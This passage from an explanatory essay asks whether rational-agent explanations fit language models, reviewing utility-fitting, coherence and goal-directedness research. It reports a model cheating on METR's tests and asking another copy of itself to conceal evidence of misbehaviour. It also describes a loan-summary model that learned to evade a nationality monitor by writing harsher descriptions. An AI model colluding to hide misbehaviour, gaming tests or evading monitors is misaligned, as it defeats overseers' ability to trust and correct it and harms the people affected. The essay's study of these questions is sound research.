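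A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and told it about incidents during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment is evidence against an innocent mistake, because a system that thought it was following the rules would have no obvious reason to hide what it did. This argument also assumes some rationality, because it assumes the model hides things for a reason. The evidence depends on how accurate and complete OpenAI's disclosures were. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

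METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. It also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to avoid detection. A well-behaved model and one that hides its misbehaviour would look the same in an ordinary test, so evaluators would need much deeper access to the developer's systems to tell them apart.

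Researchers could also look inside the network for a quantity that is higher for the options the model goes on to choose. If they raised that quantity for an honest solution and the model then dropped its shortcut, they would have good evidence that it was comparing options rather than following a fixed pattern. If a quantity like this were linked to pain in an animal, we might have a reason to say that it measures what the animal dislikes and perversely seeks. Without some such link in the model, it is hard to see what describing the model this way would add.

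## How well rational-agent explanations fit language models

Anyone who tries to infer a system's goals from its behaviour assumes that it has goals. Some researchers think this assumption is safe for any very capable AI system, because a system with conflicting preferences would keep losing things it wanted. If they are right, rational-agent explanations should become more accurate as AI systems improve.

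### Does a capable system have to be coherent?

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). If the woman with circular preferences between tea, coffee and juice starts with juice, she will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for juice. She then has the drink she started with and three pence less. Omohundro argued that a system able to redesign itself would remove weaknesses like this and come to act as if it were maximising expected utility.

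Supporters of the argument often cite mathematical results they call coherence theorems. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One condition rules out cycles like the woman's. Another, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

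The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that these results aren't enough to support the argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent meets their conditions, but they didn't prove that an agent will lose anything by violating them. That claim needs a separate argument, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness, one of the conditions, fails.

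Suppose a man can't decide between a holiday in Rome and one in Tokyo, and adding £50 to the Rome trip doesn't help. He isn't indifferent, because if he valued the two trips equally, the £50 would tip the balance. He has a gap in his preferences. He could lose the £50 by swapping Rome with £50 for Tokyo, then Tokyo for Rome without the £50. He can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. Once he has given up Rome with £50, he will refuse Rome without it. This rule protects him even though no single utility function represents his preferences.

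Thornley's reply is convincing as a criticism of the theorems, but it leaves open whether training will produce utility maximisers for some other reason, for instance because developers reward models for getting the highest score they can. The reply also shows that a sensible agent may be harder to predict than the theorems suggest. To predict whether the man will accept Rome without the £50, we have to know what he turned down earlier as well as what he can choose now.

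The theorems also don't specify what counts as an outcome. If the woman regards juice she got in exchange for tea as different from the juice she started with, her preferences contain no cycle, and we can find a utility function that fits whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that wants to do exactly what it does raises the same problem. The claim that a system maximises utility predicts something only if we list the outcomes in advance and check whether one set of utilities fits its choices between them.

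### Utilities fitted to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran a check of this kind on 23 language models, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Each question described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders.

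They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency, and chose the values that best fitted the answers using the formula

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts a number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. If x's average utility is one unit higher than y's, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time.

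The formula predicted larger models' answers more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

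Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models acquire value systems as they get larger. Their results show that we can use some of a large model's answers to predict others of the same kind. But a model could rank a cure for a disease above an asteroid strike because people nearly always do so in their writing, and still do nothing to bring about cures. The museum question is better evidence that the utilities affect other behaviour, but in answering it the model only names a painting and doesn't act to save one.

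Their most widely reported finding was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. They calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is

exp((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a)

An exchange rate of ten to one needn't reflect a strong preference. The rate is ten when the difference in b is 2.3 times a. If a model barely responds to the number of lives, its a is very small, so even a slight preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate. In an invented example, a is 0.1, the difference in b is 0.23, and both outcomes have a spread of 1. The model would then choose one Japanese life over one American life only 56% of the time.

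The wording of the question also matters. Models were asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer, so a model could treat the options as two pieces of news rather than two actions it might take. In later tests with a reworded question, GPT-4o showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked for this kind of problem by translating the questions, changing the punctuation and phrasing, relabelling the options, and placing the questions after long extracts from software projects. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed. They also found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They treated this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders improved their predictions.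 But in such cases, the letter a model tends to choose is a better predictor of a single answer than its utilities are.

In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a broader set of tests, consisting of reasoning problems, economic games and psychological questionnaires, and larger models again generally scored as more rational. They tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 2, which newer ones have since overtaken. Some of the questionnaires ask how much respondents enjoy thinking or reflect on themselves, and a model can give answers that score as rational without reasoning any better.

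### Improving one option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, gave newer models a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally still prefer A after we improve A. They took 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. Versions of a statement about press freedom, for example, might range from heavy censorship to full independence. Human reviewers and another model checked the order. The researchers had the models they were testing compare all seven versions with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each.

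This gives seven choice rates for each statement and comparison. A set of seven rates passes if the rate never falls as the statement improves. The table shows the share of sets that passed for four models, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
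| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average over all 16 models and settings was 59.5%. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best, which counts against the idea that preferences simply become more coherent with size. Reasoning made a larger difference than size. With reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest did without it.

The test is strict, because a single small dip makes a set fail. If each of the six steps from one version to the next had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of sets would pass (0.92⁶). So a model could respond correctly to nearly every improvement and still score close to the average.

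The test can also be too lenient, because a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass without responding to the improvements. Ajayi and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6's average choice rates were notably flat, which may partly explain its high scores. It may also have had an advantage because it wrote the statements.

When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, but their choices didn't always reflect that ranking when they compared the versions with something unrelated. These failures were most common on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence that the failures aren't just noise, since noise should affect every subject equally. But noise would cause more failures wherever a model saw little difference between neighbouring versions.

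Thornley's preference gaps suggest another explanation. If a model has no settled preference between a statement about religion and one about animals, slightly improving either statement needn't create a preference. How often the model picks a statement could then rise and fall between versions. A question that allows only "A" or "B" can't distinguish such a gap from a confused preference, because the model has to pick one in both cases.

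Even with these failures, the models were fairly predictable. A simple formula based on a statement's version and the alternative it was paired with predicted choices the researchers had held back. Given one case where a model chose the statement and one where it didn't, the formula gave the first case the higher probability about 92% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the version labels, this fell to 66%. An agent explanation can therefore predict most of a model's choices and still be wrong about how its preferences fit together.

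Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied how models chose between two real-world tasks, and again found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. It also mentions research by Yamin and colleagues that examined models' actual choices and found only moderate coherence. The results depend partly on how each test defines coherence, since a model can rank a fixed list of tasks consistently and still respond erratically when one of them improves slightly.

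### Writing for Reddit or for school

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between outcomes, both with no other task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. People usually use language models as part of a larger task, and translating a prompt or changing its punctuation doesn't test how that task affects the model's choices.

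The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts. The correlation between the rankings in any two contexts averaged 0.96, so saving lives generally stayed above receiving money, and debt stayed near the bottom. But on average, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other contexts.

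The ratio between two outcomes' utilities also changed across the five contexts. For a typical pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. These figures compare the extremes, so they exaggerate the usual difference between two contexts, which was a factor of about 1.55. Ratios are also very sensitive to small changes when a utility is close to zero. If an outcome's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.3, every ratio with that utility as the numerator triples, although the model's choices may barely change.

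A human ghostwriter would also make different choices for a school essay and a video blog, and we wouldn't conclude that her values had changed. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't tell a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants. If only the prediction changed, we can still explain the model's choices by a constant aim of writing something suitable. But the fitted utilities would then describe an imagined blogger, and we would be wrong to use them to predict what the model will do when managing somebody's money.

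### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

If a model is pursuing the wrong goal, we might expect it to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same tasks many times and splitting their errors into squared bias and variance, as with the guesses about a parcel's weight. Here bias is how far a model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

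error-incoherence = variance / error

A model's error-incoherence is 0 if it gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 if its results vary but are right on average. For a set of questions, the researchers add up the variance and divide it by the total error.

Error-incoherence needs careful interpretation because a more accurate model can score higher on it. If a model scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and answers a question correctly with probability a, its average squared error is 1 − a, its squared bias is (1 − a)² and its variance is a(1 − a). Its error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is therefore equal to a. A model that is right 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that is right 10% of the time has 0.1. The more accurate model seems more incoherent only because its rare failures differ from its usual behaviour. Hägele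 and colleagues scored programming tasks in much this way, according to which tests the code passed, and used a related measure based on probabilities for multiple-choice questions.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in tests of Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The questions that led to longer reasoning were also harder. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so the simple calculation above would suggest that error-incoherence should fall on those questions, which makes the rise more striking.

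The pattern also held for repeated attempts at the same question. The researchers split each model's attempts into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The longer ones were more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason for longer when it is already confused. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but Claude Sonnet 4.

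The effect of model size on coherence depended on how difficult the questions were. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their remaining error came from variance. This shift towards variance was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks became larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

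Forecasters may therefore find it easier to predict that a model will sometimes fail a long task than to predict how it will fail. Combining several attempts reduces this variability. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, as it did for the parcel. Averaging isn't possible for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

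Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence supports only part of this conclusion, because they chose tasks where they thought developers had rewarded the right behavior. They warn that bias could come to dominate where developers haven't. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests may be an example.

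A steady goal can also produce varied results. A student who only wants to leave an exam early may guess at random on every hard question. Her answers will vary from one attempt to the next even though her goal stays the same. To detect that goal, we would have to measure how soon she leaves.

The researchers also argue that only a tiny share of possible systems optimise a fixed objective, so we shouldn't expect AI systems to do so without considerable effort. But the share of possible systems that can write working programs is also tiny, and training has produced some. It matters more whether developers are making the effort, and they do train models to achieve high scores. The study's models all date from 2025, so we can't tell from it how far newer training has changed the balance between bias and variance.

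### Measuring whether "agent" is the better description

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed a way to compare two of Dennett's stances. They describe a device by how it responds to each input, and an agent by a goal it pursues. They then use Bayes' rule to determine which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

Suppose a cleaning robot enters ten different rooms and turns towards the dirt in each. A device description needs a separate entry for every room, left or right. If all the possible lists are equally likely, the probability of these ten turns is

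(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024

An agent description might say that the robot wants dirt, light, warmth or its dock, each with probability 1/4, and turns towards what it wants 90% of the time. The probability that it wants dirt and makes these ten turns is

1/4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.087

This is about 89 times as high, so if we began by thinking the two descriptions equally likely, we should now strongly prefer the agent description.

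If the robot had turned left ten times in the *same* room, a single entry would cover all ten turns, and the device description would give them a probability of 1/2. The agent description could give them at most 0.35 (0.9¹⁰), even if everything the robot might want were on the left. So ascribing a goal helps much more when the same goal predicts behaviour in many different situations than when one situation is repeated.

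Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a particular goal improves our predictions. They compare the best predictions from a noisy-choice rule, like the one researchers use to infer goals, with guessing that every action is equally likely. For a robot that turns towards the dirt 80% of the time, the average improvement is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

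A robot that always turns towards the dirt scores 1 bit, and one that turns at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal its actions can't affect, so we can't credit the robot with wanting rain. But if the noisy-choice rule can favour worse options, a robot that always turns away from the dirt also scores 1 bit, so the score doesn't show whether the robot is seeking dirt or avoiding it.

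Both measures depend on which goals and which rival descriptions we consider. For a language model, a better rival is that it writes whatever usually follows in texts of that kind, since random choice is too weak a comparison. Ajayi and colleagues included GLM-4.5 Base, a model with no training beyond text prediction. It passed their strict test only 10% of the time, but for 99% of the statements, how good each version was still helped predict the model's choices. Much of the order in models' preferences may therefore come from their training text. To show that an agent description adds something, researchers would have to find choices that a fitted goal predicts but common patterns in text don't.

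### Reasons as justifications

The intentional stance takes little effort to use. If a woman asks a model to find the cheapest flight that arrives before noon, she can predict that it will reject a cheaper one that lands at 3 p.m. Nobody could make the same prediction by following billions of weights, and she couldn't work out which flight the model will choose from knowing how developers trained it.

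Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends such explanations for a different purpose. He considers automated decisions, such as those on loans and bail, where the person affected wants to know whether the decision was justified. He argues that an explanation is often good enough if it has roughly the form of beliefs and desires and tracks what the system does, even though critics object that simple explanations leave out how a network really calculates its answer. We already explain official decisions this way, as when we say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him. We accept that explanation without asking to inspect her brain, which is about as hard to understand as a neural network.

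Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan application, and the bank explains that the system judged the applicant's income too low to cover the repayments. The applicant can check whether the system had the right income and ask whether a higher one would have changed the result. A complete list of the system's calculations would be much less useful to him.

This is a good argument, but it depends heavily on the second condition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. Explaining such a description by the applicant's weak finances would have had the right form but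 been false. The bank could find this out by changing only the nationality on an application and seeing whether the summary became harsher.

Zerilli wrote about systems trained on labelled examples to sort cases or make predictions. A language model can also write an explanation of its own decision, which may sound reasonable whether or not it reflects how the model reached that decision. The bank would have to test that explanation in the same way.

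### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Smith and colleagues ask whether the loan model was trying to hide its bias or had just acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. The answer makes no difference to the rejected applicant, but it matters for predicting what the model will do under a new monitor. A model trying to hide its bias might find another way to do it, while a habit would probably continue unchanged.

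A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play, may expect its owner to believe it, or may have learned only that whining gets the door open. If it whines just as much when the owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Language models are easier to test than dogs because we can run the same model repeatedly from the same starting point and change one detail of what it has apparently learned.

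Changing the prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. Suppose a model usually says that a company's office is in Manchester, but directs a customer to Leeds when its prompt includes the information that the office has moved there. The two answers conflict, but the model needn't be lying in either. Smith and colleagues warn researchers against treating such contradictions as deception, because the prompt may have changed the model's belief.

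This is consistent with the intentional stance. Dennett's first rule is to attribute to a system the beliefs it ought to have given its information, and the prompt is part of a model's information. An observer who has read the prompt would therefore expect the answer "Leeds". The stance is harder to apply when a belief changes with something that isn't evidence. If the model gave different answers about the office depending on whether it was writing an essay or a Reddit post, we would struggle to say where it thought the office was.

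Role-play causes a related difficulty. If a user asks a model to play a dishonest car dealer, it may say that a faulty car is in perfect condition. We can predict the model's next lines well by ascribing beliefs and desires to the dealer. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone, since it may only be following an instruction to write fiction. An observer can deal with this by ascribing the beliefs and desires to the character in one conversation rather than to the model as a whole. But then they may be useless for predicting the next conversation, when the model might be playing a doctor.

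### When to stop explaining by reasons

It makes sense to look for an explanation other than rational agency when a system's behaviour changes with something that gives it no reason to change. For example, GPT-4 had trouble decoding ciphers when the hidden message was improbable, as facts about its training predicted. Similarly, a model may answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Saying that it tends to answer "A" when undecided predicts this as well as saying that it likes the letter, without assuming an extra desire.

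If a system behaves the same way after we change something its supposed reason depends on, as when a dog keeps whining at a sceptical owner, we should suspect a habit. If we can save the rational-agent explanation only by ascribing a new false belief to the system after every failure, an explanation based on its training or mechanism will usually be simpler and more useful.

Even when a rational-agent explanation of a model's behavior is correct, we sometimes also need to know what mechanism produced the behavior. Someone who wants to stop a model from taking shortcuts has to know which training rewards encouraged them or which parts of the network produce them. Knowing that the model's goal was a high score doesn't help much. Both explanations can be true, because training may have given the model that goal.

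Rational-agent explanations need the most care when they are used to predict behavior in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a model has been polite and accurate in a million customer conversations, and a company now wants to let it approve payments. The model may have been trying to help customers, to get good ratings or to write what a good assistant would write. These explanations fit nearly all the old conversations equally well, so those conversations are little help in choosing between them. Their predictions may differ when a customer offers a top rating in return for a refund he isn't owed. Before relying on any of these explanations, the company should test the model on such cases with imaginary money, varying the details enough that a habit and a goal would lead to different payments.
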